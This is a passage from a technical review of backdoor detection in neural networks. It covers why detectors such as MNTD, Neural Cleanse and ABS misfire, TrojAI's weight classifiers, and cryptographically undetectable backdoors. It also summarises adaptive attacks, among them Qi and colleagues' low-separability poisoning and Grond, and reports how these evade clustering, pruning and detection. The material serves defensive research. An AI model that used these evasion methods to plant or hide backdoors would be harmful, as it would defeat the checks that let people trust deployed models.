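Blended triggers gave nearly the same accuracies. The AUC for patches on CIFAR-10 was 96% in this replication, so the ranking was fine, but the threshold was so low that the meta-classifiers flagged almost every model.

A smaller test in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* used 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with the VGG16 architecture, all trained until they stopped improving. Five meta-classifiers voted on each network. Their thresholds lay between −4.29 and 0.13, but their median scores on the test networks lay between 2.51 and 13.27, so they flagged nearly all the networks, including the clean ones. Accuracy was 50% and the AUC was 49.6%.

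The false alarms on clean networks are the most informative part of this result, because judging the other 20 networks clean would not have been a clear mistake. Their backdoors were dormant and would become active only after quantization, which compresses a network's weights into 8-bit numbers. Accuracy was still 50% after quantization, with an AUC of 46.5%, but quantization also restricts the outputs that MNTD uses. Largely the same researchers carried out both replications, so they count as evidence from one group.

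### Scores that rise with training

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the shift. In the original code, the shadow models train on 2% of the data for 100 epochs and the test models on 50% of the data for 4 epochs. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 100, a clean shadow model and a clean test model both get 1,000 weight updates. The shadow model gets 10 per epoch and the test model gets 250.

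The researchers kept the meta-classifiers as they were and changed only how the test models were trained.

| CIFAR-10 test models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original settings, patch trigger | 96% |
| Clean models trained for 8 epochs instead of 4, patch trigger | about 50% |
| Backdoored models trained for 1 epoch instead of 4, blended trigger | about 65% |
| VGG11 networks, all trained for 50 epochs | 43.2% |
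| VGG11 networks, clean ones trained for 100 epochs and backdoored ones for 50 | 13.3% |

Smaller batches or more data for the clean models also lowered the AUC. Each of these changes gives the clean models more training, and better-trained models got higher scores whether or not they had a backdoor. The median score of the clean VGG11 networks rose from 46.8 to 82.9 when training doubled, although their accuracy barely changed (from 80.0% to 80.7%). The backdoored networks had a median score of 45.2.

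The VGG11 tests used only 20 models of each kind, so an AUC near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The AUC of 43.2% is therefore compatible with chance, but the AUC of 13.3%, which means the clean network scored higher in about 87% of pairs, is not. VGG11 also has a different architecture from the shadow models, so these two tests do not isolate the effect of training. The test with 8 epochs does, because the architecture stayed the same.

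Qiu and colleagues suggest that MNTD responds to how completely a model has learned its task, including the easy extra task of recognising a trigger. The original set-up could encourage this, because with 20% poisoning a backdoored shadow model trains on 1,200 images instead of 1,000. If both kinds of model train for the same number of epochs, the backdoored one gets 1,200 updates and the clean one 1,000. The test models have the same imbalance. Part of a meta-classifier's AUC could therefore come from detecting longer training, and that part would disappear if a supplier trained clean models for longer.

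This explanation is an inference from the published settings. A simple control would be to give the clean shadow models 200 duplicate images, so that clean and backdoored models get the same number of updates and only the triggers and labels differ.

The form of the outputs may matter too. The released code uses logits, the raw class scores before softmax. Further training can enlarge the logits without changing any label. For example, if logits of 2 and 0 become 4 and 0, the label stays the same but the probabilities go from 88% and 12% to 98% and 2%. A meta-classifier trained on small logits may not be reliable on much larger ones.

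A defender could train shadow models as thoroughly as the suspect model, but this makes MNTD much less appealing. Qiu and colleagues estimate that fully training one ResNet50, a common 50-layer network, takes about an hour, and argue that a customer with the computing power to train thousands of shadow models should train the model they want instead. This argument is persuasive for a customer who outsourced the training to save computing time, but less so for the marketplaces and customers with little data that Xu and colleagues had in mind.

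### Fixed thresholds in other detectors

A published threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest trigger for each class and compares the smallest of all, min(L), with the median. Its anomaly index is

AI = |min(L) − median(L)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where L is the list of trigger sizes and MAD is the median distance of those sizes from their own median. The detector flags a model if the index exceeds 2. In a model with two classes and trigger sizes of 5 and 95, the median is 50 and both distances are 45, so the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any other two different sizes give the same result. As Qiu and colleagues prove, Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, however obvious its backdoor.

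They also tested Neural Cleanse on one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four large architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both as backdoored in two others and neither in the remaining five.

ABS stimulates single neurons and reconstructs triggers from the suspicious ones. It flags a model if a reconstructed trigger works on more than 88% of images. In one test, the highest success rate in a clean network ranged from 9% to 58%, depending on the architecture and the data. When 11% of the training data carried the trigger, backdoored models stayed below the threshold even though the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues still consider Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors and MNTD the least.

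### When backdoors are rare

Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms if few models have backdoors. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models in a marketplace are backdoored, and the marketplace's detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
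| Clean | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 59 or so alerts are right, or about 15%. If π is the share of backdoored models, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of correct alerts is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In a test set where half of the models have backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal spread, its error rates correspond to an AUC of 98%, slightly above MNTD's original average.

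The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alerts to be right. Confirming a rate that low at 95% confidence takes more than 256 clean models, because a detector with no false alarms on 256 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alerts that are correct to 77% if its errors were independent of the first one's. The errors of the five meta-classifiers in the VGG16 test weren't independent. All five had learned from the same kind of shadow models and their thresholds were all too low, so a majority vote didn't help.

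In this example, a pass is more informative than an alert because it reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

### How TrojAI built its model sets

Most research groups can't train enough models to study these errors properly. But starting in 2020, test teams in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes these models, which range from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

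For each round of the competition, the test team released a training set of labelled models and kept a test set secret. Competing teams submitted software, which ran on isolated government machines, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours, which let them gradually adapt to the test set. The organisers used a third, holdout set to measure how much they had adapted.

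The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 each for testing and holdout. The early image classifiers learned from artificial pictures of traffic signs in front of street scenes, with coloured polygons as triggers. Some later triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. The number of training models also fell, in some rounds to one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that need fewer examples.

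Detectors often flagged ordinary errors as backdoors. The test team therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and withheld those that missed its accuracy criteria. False positives remained a major problem throughout. Models from ordinary suppliers have not been screened this way, so they could well cause more false positives.

TrojAI at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the loss that MNTD's meta-classifier minimises. If a model is clean, reporting a 90% probability of a backdoor gives a loss of 2.3, and reporting 100% gives an infinite loss. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and clipping extreme ones, so the programme made AUC its main measure. AUC was a reasonable choice for comparing detectors, but the change reduced the incentive to produce probabilities that an auditor could use for a single model.

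### A linear classifier for weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* describes a detector that examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It treats the weights as a long list of numbers and learns which of them differ between clean and backdoored models.

1. Collect labelled clean and backdoored models of one architecture. Leave out any tensor (block of weights) whose size varies, such as a final layer for different numbers of classes.
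2. Normalise the weights. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its values and, if all the models started from the same pre-trained network, subtract that network's weights.
3. Train a separate classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that best separate models held out from training.
4. Within these tensors, keep the 1,000 weights that individually separate the two kinds of model best.
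5. Train a logistic regression on these 1,000 numbers.

For step 4, the defender calculates an AUC for each weight k and ranks the weights by

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

A weight that is usually higher in backdoored models is as useful as one that is usually lower. If a weight is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three clean models and 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 in three backdoored ones, the backdoored value is higher in eight of nine pairs. Its AUC is 89% and σ is 0.39. The final classifier multiplies each selected weight x by a learned coefficient w and turns the sum into a probability:

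p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Choosing 1,000 numbers out of millions can easily lead to overfitting. If 20 clean and 20 backdoored models each had ten million independent weights unrelated to the backdoor, the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups would all have AUCs above about 86% or below about 14% by chance. The method therefore uses held-out models in step 3, and again in step 5 to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients.

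Models that start from random weights also need the values within each tensor sorted, because their hidden units can appear in any order. Two networks can compute the same function with the rows of a weight matrix swapped, so the same position in the list can correspond to different hidden units. Sorting removes this difference but discards the weights' original positions. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8).

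It is less clear what the classifier detects. In one TrojAI image round, the average size of the weights did not help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that received the size of each tensor separately reached 64% accuracy, so the weights did contain some information about whether a model was backdoored.

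### Scores and failures

Reese and colleagues report the following AUCs for the basic version, which does not sort the weights, in three image rounds.

| Task | Training models | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 99% | 96% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 52% | 93% |

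The first two results are excellent for such a simple method, though they fall to 90% and 97% if the pre-trained weights are not subtracted. In the third round, the classifier did barely better than chance, while a detector based on general statistics of the weights reached 75% and one that used patterns of misclassification on triggered inputs reached 76%. A method that analysed gradients also failed, and Reese and colleagues suggest that the round's varied triggers may have left inconsistent traces.

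The linear classifier's probabilities are less reliable than its rankings. In a round with game-playing agents, its AUC was 89%, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as reporting a 50% probability for every model. In the failed image round, its cross-entropy was 1.14, which is worse than reporting 50% every time.

Sorting made a large difference in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models all started from random weights. Each task had 250 labelled models, with 10% used for testing in repeated trials.

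| Task | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 100% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 44% | 90% |

Sorting can also destroy useful information. It lowered the AUC from 100% to 80% for the ResNet models in the September 2022 round, which all came from the same pre-trained network. Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues report 99% for the sorted version across the whole round, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

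### Models unlike the training examples

The best TrojAI scores depend on the training and test models being made in the same way. Models fine-tuned from one network stay close to it, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made backdoors significantly easier to find. A linear classifier can learn the small changes that this team's poisoning made to that network. A supplier who started from another network, used other data or trained for longer would change many of the same weights for harmless reasons. The 99% score in September 2022 therefore applies to a defender who has the original network and an average of 96 labelled models per architecture, all made in the same way as the suspect model.

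There is some evidence that weight classifiers can handle unfamiliar triggers. One experiment used 400 small networks trained on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. With sorting, the linear classifier reached an AUC of up to 99% even when it was trained on one trigger and tested on the other. The architectures and training methods stayed the same, so this result is little evidence of how well the classifier would work on models from a different supplier.

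An unfamiliar architecture requires a new classifier, since the selected positions refer to specific tensors. In a test of weight statistics with a fixed data set and trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that this comparison mixes several effects, because larger models also supply more features, which require more training examples. They also report that techniques developed for images often failed on text and that teams had to work substantially to adapt them.

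One method in the final report can work without example models. It adds up the final-layer weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. If a backdoor sends every image with the trigger to one class, that class tends to have unusually large positive weights. The test would therefore probably miss an all-to-all backdoor. The normal variation in these sums also depends on the architecture and the data, so the developers recommend setting the threshold on a large collection of clean and backdoored models if one is available.

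### From an alert to evidence

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew. It searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, which takes far more computing time per model than running a weight classifier. Weight analysis did best on smaller models with a good set of examples. It also suited fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

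Trigger inversion also produces a result the auditor can check, by pasting the reconstructed trigger onto clean images and seeing whether the model's output changes. One TrojAI team proposes screening models by their weights first and using trigger inversion to verify the alerts. In the marketplace example, this would mean about 59 compute-intensive searches instead of 1,000, but the backdoored model that passed the weight screening would never be searched.

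A working trigger does not prove an attack, because clean models can have natural backdoors. This may not matter much to an auditor deciding whether to deploy the model, since an attacker could exploit a natural backdoor as well as a planted one. It matters more to someone who wants to accuse the supplier.

The final report advises organisations to have models tested before critical use by a dedicated red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses) or a certification body. It also recommends checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring deployed models, because no single safeguard is sufficient. Repairing a model does not replace these measures, because TrojAI's methods could weaken a backdoor but defenders could not be certain they had removed it completely.

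## Triggers that leave no separate cluster

Activation clustering relies on latent separability, which holds for most published attacks, but a backdoor can work without it. Some attacks make triggered and clean images overlap in activation space, and others reduce the traces a backdoor leaves in a network's weights.

### Why triggered images usually form their own group

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for why poisoned images often form their own cluster within the target class.

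One explanation for why triggered images form a separate cluster is that the trigger produces a strong signal. A stickered stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so to classify it as a speed-limit sign, the network has to respond to the sticker strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the image. Clean speed-limit signs produce no such response. The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, recognising clean speed-limit signs by their digits and triggered images by the sticker alone. These tasks are almost unrelated, so the network need not represent the two kinds of image in the same way.

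Qi and colleagues checked six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images carrying the target label (0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class). Silhouette scores for the true split between poisoned and clean images ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. Plots for three other triggers, including the WaNet warp, also showed separate groups, although these attacks needed 2% of the training set.

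### What training requires

Training rewards the model for giving the label in the training data, but doesn't require clean and triggered images to form separate groups of activations. In the invented three-unit traffic-sign network, the speed-limit score is the sum of units 2 and 3. A clean speed-limit sign has activations of (0.1, 2.0, 0.0). A stickered stop sign could get the same scores with activations of (0.1, 0.0, 2.0), which are 2.8 away from the clean sign's. It could also get them with (0.1, 2.0, 0.0), which are identical to the clean sign's. The training loss is the same in both cases.

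Latent separability is therefore common in backdoored networks but not guaranteed. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more broadly that finding poisoned images is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Every defence relies on such an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it.

This example shows how k-means behaves as the activations of clean and triggered images move closer together. Suppose a class contains eight clean images and two triggered ones. The clean activations are at (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1). The first number reflects a harmless feature, such as the size of the sign, and the second is the response to the sticker. K-means splits the images into two clusters to minimize the total squared distance between activations and their cluster means.

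| Triggered images | Total if the split isolates them | Total if the split follows sign size | Cluster accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) and (3, 6) | 12.5 | 52.8 | 100% |
| (2, 2) and (3, 2) | 12.5 | 8.0 | 50% |
| (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) | 12.5 | 4.4 | 50% |

In the last two rows, each cluster contains four clean images and one with the trigger. Whichever cluster the defender deletes, the decision to keep or delete is right for only five of the ten images.

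In the middle row, a straight line still separates the triggered images from the clean ones perfectly, but k-means misses them because the size of the signs varies more than the response to the sticker. The triggered images' second number is three standard deviations above the average for clean images, so a defender who knew how clean images vary could still find them. In the last row, the triggered images are in the middle of the clean group, so a defender can no longer find them by their distance from it.

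### Hidden in the image, the activations or the weights

Which checks a stealthy backdoor weakens depends on where the attacker has hidden it.

| What the attacker makes hard to see | Checks that this weakens | Checks that it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger in the image | A person looking at the images; searches for a small patch, such as Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering |
| The difference in activations | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, distribution tests on the same activations | Visual inspection, weight analysis |
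| The change in the weights | Weight classifiers, pruning of suspicious neurons | Visual inspection, searches of the training set |

MNTD does not fit into this table because it uses only a model's outputs. A backdoor with an invisible trigger or inconspicuous weights can still change the outputs on MNTD's tuned queries. An attacker has to control those outputs to evade MNTD, and the randomised version of MNTD makes this harder.

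A warping trigger is almost invisible in the image but leaves clear traces in the activations and weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) suspect that a trigger changing few pixels needs a stronger response inside the network to have the same effect.

### Attacks that reduce the separation

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, one with a blended trigger and one with patches, that counter both of the causes they proposed for the separation between poisoned and clean images. The network responds less strongly to the trigger and can't ignore the rest of the image, so the poisoned images scatter among the clean ones. The attacker changes only part of the training set and has no influence on the training itself.

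The table shows the share of poisoned images with the target label that each of four detectors removed from CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE is a stronger variant of spectral signatures that uses robust statistics, and SCAn is a clustering method that uses some clean images.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
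| Patch | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Blend | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Faint image-dependent pattern | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 0.39 |
| Generated image-dependent trigger | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Correctly labelled poison | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Source-specific patch | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive blend | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
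| Adaptive patch | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

Activation clustering scored 0% on both adaptive attacks, but this is little evidence of their stealth, because it also missed every image with the ordinary blended trigger. That is unsurprising, since the 150 poisoned images made up only 3% of the target class and the method also did poorly at low poisoning rates in other tests. With 300 ordinary blended images, it removed 85.3% of them. The averages near 33% and 67% probably mean that a detector found nearly all the poisoned images in one or two of the three runs and none in the others.

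The results for SPECTRE are much better evidence. It removed at least 96% of the poison in all six ordinary attacks and at most 7% in the adaptive ones. After the researchers retrained the network on the data SPECTRE had cleaned, the adaptive blend still worked on 69.0% of triggered images and the adaptive patch on 94.8%. The test favoured the defender, because Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the rough number of images to remove and, where data augmentation affected a result, reported the one more favourable to the defence.

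In one control experiment, SPECTRE still removed 84% of the images poisoned with an ordinary blended trigger when there were only 50 of them, so a low poisoning rate isn't enough to hide the trigger. In another, it removed 94.7% of the poison when the attacker used the same patches without the adaptive design, so the patches alone aren't enough either.

The adaptive blend was harder to detect but less effective, working on 76.5% of triggered images before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blend. It became easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, or 2% of the training set. Even with 150 images, a linear classifier given labels for the poisoned images found some difference between the groups. The adaptive attacks therefore resemble the middle row of the toy example more than the last row.

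Results on other data and networks were less clear. On Imagenette, activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poisoned images from ordinary attacks either, so their failure on the adaptive attacks can't be attributed to the adaptation. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, spectral signatures still removed 59.3% of the adaptive blended images and 53.3% of the adaptive patched ones. Qi and colleagues have shown that poisoned and clean images don't always separate in latent space, but not that every detector relying on this separation will miss every adaptive attack.

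### Source-specific triggers and SCAn

A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on warning signs. The network's output depends on what the image shows as well as whether it has a sticker, which reduces the separation between the activations of poisoned and clean images.

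*Demon in the Variant* (2019) presents SCAn as a defence that can handle such triggers. SCAn treats each activation vector r as the centre μ of its group plus random variation ε:

r = μ + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix S

The matrix S, which is the same for all classes, describes which activations vary a lot among ordinary images, which vary little and which vary together. SCAn uses it to check whether a class consists of one group or two. In the middle row of the toy example, the centres of the clean and triggered groups are only 1.5 apart, and k-means is influenced more by the size of the signs. But the gap is large relative to the usual variation in the sticker response, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

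SCAn needs some clean images to do this. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data was enough to defeat an attack with up to eight triggers. SCAn also needs the triggered images themselves, so a buyer who has only a finished model and clean photographs can't use it.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, SCAn removed all the source-specific poison from CIFAR-10, while activation clustering removed 33.1%. On German traffic signs, with 0.3% of the training set mislabelled, neither method removed any of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 97.5% of it, but also 17.8% of the clean images. Knowing how clean images vary helped SCAn on CIFAR-10 but did not make it reliable across datasets.

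### Traces in the weights

Whatever a trigger looks like, the backdoor ends up in the network's weights. Xu and Koffas therefore tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including several that prune or retrain suspicious parts of a network. To see where a backdoor sits, they measured how much each neuron's output changes when an image x becomes its triggered version x′:

TAC = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over a few clean images

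Here f is the neuron's output. In the invented traffic-sign network, adding the sticker to a stop sign changes unit 1 by 0.1, unit 2 by 0 and unit 3 by 3.0. In real backdoored networks, the trigger also changed a few neurons' outputs much more than the rest. Removing those neurons disabled ten existing attacks with little loss of accuracy. A defender can't calculate this measure without the trigger, but some pruning and fine-tuning methods find these neurons indirectly.

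Xu and Koffas also built their own attack, Grond, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons so that no small group stands out. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method that reduces unusually large weights.

| Attack | No defence | Average after four pruning methods | Average after five fine-tuning methods | After FT-SAM |
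|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

The warp is the hardest of the first three triggers to see, but it was the easiest to remove. FT-SAM also did well against the adaptive blend, which Qi and colleagues had designed to be hard to detect from activations. But that test used a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attack starts to become easier to detect from activations well below that number. The result does not show that weight-based methods would catch the same attack at 0.3%.

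Xu and Koffas call the neglect of weights a blind spot of existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, at least one pruning or fine-tuning method cut the success rate of every earlier attack to below 60%. But on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, an earlier attack called AdvDoor kept a success rate of 61% to 100% against all three defences that Xu and Koffas tried.

Pruning and fine-tuning repair a model without first checking whether it is backdoored. Xu and Koffas tested detection separately, running five detectors on 20 Grond models at each of three poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the 20 models at a 5% rate, two at 1% and one at 0.5%. None of the other four detectors flagged more than five models at any rate.

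These detection results are hard to interpret because the counts cover only backdoored models. Without clean models for comparison, even five alerts out of 20 could be no better than chance. One detector, Unicorn, has a count of zero, although Xu and Koffas write that it tends to report every class as a backdoor target even in clean models. They did not test activation clustering or MNTD. Their evidence that Grond is also hard to detect from activations is mainly plots in which poisoned and clean images mix.

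### What the attacker controls

Grond requires control of the training process. Someone who only contributes images can't adjust the weights during training or check whether the backdoor has spread evenly. Qi and colleagues note that earlier attacks had made triggered and clean activations indistinguishable, but only when the attacker controlled training. They left open whether data poisoning alone could do this.

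If the attacker only poisons data, the defender can also intervene in training. One such method, CT, adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The random labels destroy the normal link between an image's content and its label, but the link between the trigger and the target class survives. Images whose labels the network can still predict are therefore suspicious.

| Attack and poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
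|---|---|---|
| Adaptive patch, 1% | 494 of 500 | 570 of 49,500 |
| Adaptive patch, 0.3% | 86 of 150 | 3,825 of 49,850 |
| Grond, 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 of 47,500 |
| Grond, 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 of 49,500 |

CT finds nearly all the poisoned images at the higher poisoning rates, even though the adaptive patch evades clustering and Grond evades most repairs. At the lower rates, it misses many of them and flags thousands of clean images. Xu and Koffas explain that Grond's trigger resembles normal features of the target class, so CT's random labels disrupt the trigger along with those features.

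Other methods can still detect a trigger that leaves no separate cluster in activation space. Neural Cleanse reduced the adaptive patch's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2%, and STRIP caught 99.9% of the triggered test images while rejecting 10% of clean ones. When Qi and colleagues used a weaker trigger that STRIP caught only 5.3% of the time, the attack worked on 25.6% of images. Neither method worked well against the adaptive blend. STRIP caught 7.4% of its triggered test images, and the attack still had a 72.4% success rate after Neural Cleanse. Combining several kinds of check therefore helps against some attacks but does not guarantee detection.

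An attacker who can alter a model after delivery may avoid all of these checks. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a model appears normal until someone flips a single bit in its stored weights during deployment. An audit before deployment would examine a model whose backdoor is not yet active.

### Detecting subtle triggers from the weights of vision transformers

Some triggers that are hard to see in the image are easy to detect in the weights of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence of tokens. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, first studied how such networks represent a trigger. For each layer, they subtracted the activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger and averaged the differences:

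r = mean(triggered activations − clean activations)

To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, they removed it from the weight matrices that write to the network's main data path. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix W becomes

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Over 33 models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while average accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Even the warp and other subtle triggers moved the activations in a consistent direction. But a consistent shift may not produce a separate cluster, as the middle row of the toy example shows. The calculation also requires the trigger, so it can help analyze a known backdoor but can't detect an unknown one.

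Their detector needs neither the trigger nor any images. The last layer of the network has one row of weights cᵢ for each class i, which determines what counts as evidence for that class. The defender multiplies this row by the output weights W of the first few layers and counts the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t:

sᵢ = number of entries in |cᵢᵀW| greater than t

(The paper's text describes adding up these values instead of counting them.) A high score means that early layers push directly towards that class. The defender then compares the two highest scores:

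Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of all scores except the highest, t)

A Z above 3 marks the model as backdoored and the highest-scoring class as the target. Suppose nine classes score 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the tenth class scores 14, Z is about 4 and the defender rejects the model. If it scores 12, Z is about 2.7 and the defender accepts the model.

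Karayalçin and colleagues tested public models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. WaNet and BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, were easy to detect with many combinations of threshold and number of layers. A faint pattern that varies with the image was borderline. Patch triggers such as TrojanNN were not detected at all.

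This is the reverse of the usual order of difficulty. A plausible explanation is that a warp changes the whole image slightly, so the network can detect it in each token separately and pass the result on early, whereas a patch affects only a few tokens and has to be detected at a particular position. The check takes about a minute per model, so it is practical to add to methods that find patches. However, Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls training could bypass it fairly easily, so it is not a general solution to stealthy triggers.

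### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

Researchers who design attacks sometimes call a backdoor undetectable because it evaded the detectors they tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the word in a much stronger sense in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setup, an attacker trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

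The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h. More precisely, for every algorithm D that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

must be negligible. Any efficient detector would then have an AUC of practically 50%, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of access.

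| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender sees | Outputs on chosen inputs | The full model and its training data |
| Which models the proof covers | Any classifier | Random Fourier features; random networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker manipulates | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard to solve |

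In the black-box construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. A defender therefore can't find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so MNTD would fail however well the defender tuned its queries. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures.

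The white-box result is more surprising, because a defender with the weights and the training data still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But it applies to far fewer models. It concerns models trained with random Fourier features, where the first stage is random and training adjusts only what follows. Image classifiers such as ResNets have many trained layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow a similar backdoor.

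The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, so no efficient detector can work on every possible backdoor, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold. It does not show that a given backdoor, such as one triggered by a yellow sticker, is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning is unlikely to meet their definition of undetectable, since spectral methods can often find its traces.

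Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who only poisons data can't teach a network a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of labelled examples. If training on m labelled examples teaches the network which inputs count as triggered, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule with the same accuracy.

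For example, suppose the backdoored network misses 5% of triggered inputs and reacts to 1% of the others. If 10% of inputs are triggered, its overall error is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 1.4%, and the defender can expect about the same error. In practice, the defender needs correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs and usually has none. The theorem assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is tested, which excludes some poisoning attacks. It concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Kaneko's experiments used language models.

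For models from an untrusted trainer, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on detection. The customer could require a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, and either supply the random numbers or have the supplier prove that they are genuinely random. This makes training more expensive and doesn't work if the customer also relies on the supplier to design the procedure. Further training after delivery might disrupt a backdoor, but the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can also neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how large a change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a trigger that survives it.

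## Detecting backdoors in encoders that have no class labels

A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels and outputs a latent for each image instead of class scores. When the latent is a single vector, researchers usually call it an embedding. A developer can download such an encoder and build a classifier on it without ever seeing its training images. The missing labels, class scores and training images are much of what the three methods need.

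| Method | What it uses in a classifier | What it can use in an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training images sorted by class | Embeddings of unsorted images, often not the training images |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Values from clean and suspect images | The same, with no class to compare like with like |
| MNTD | Class scores for ten queries | Embeddings of ten queries |

The harm also appears in a different place. A backdoored encoder gives a wrong embedding, which does nothing until another component uses it.

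### How these encoders learn

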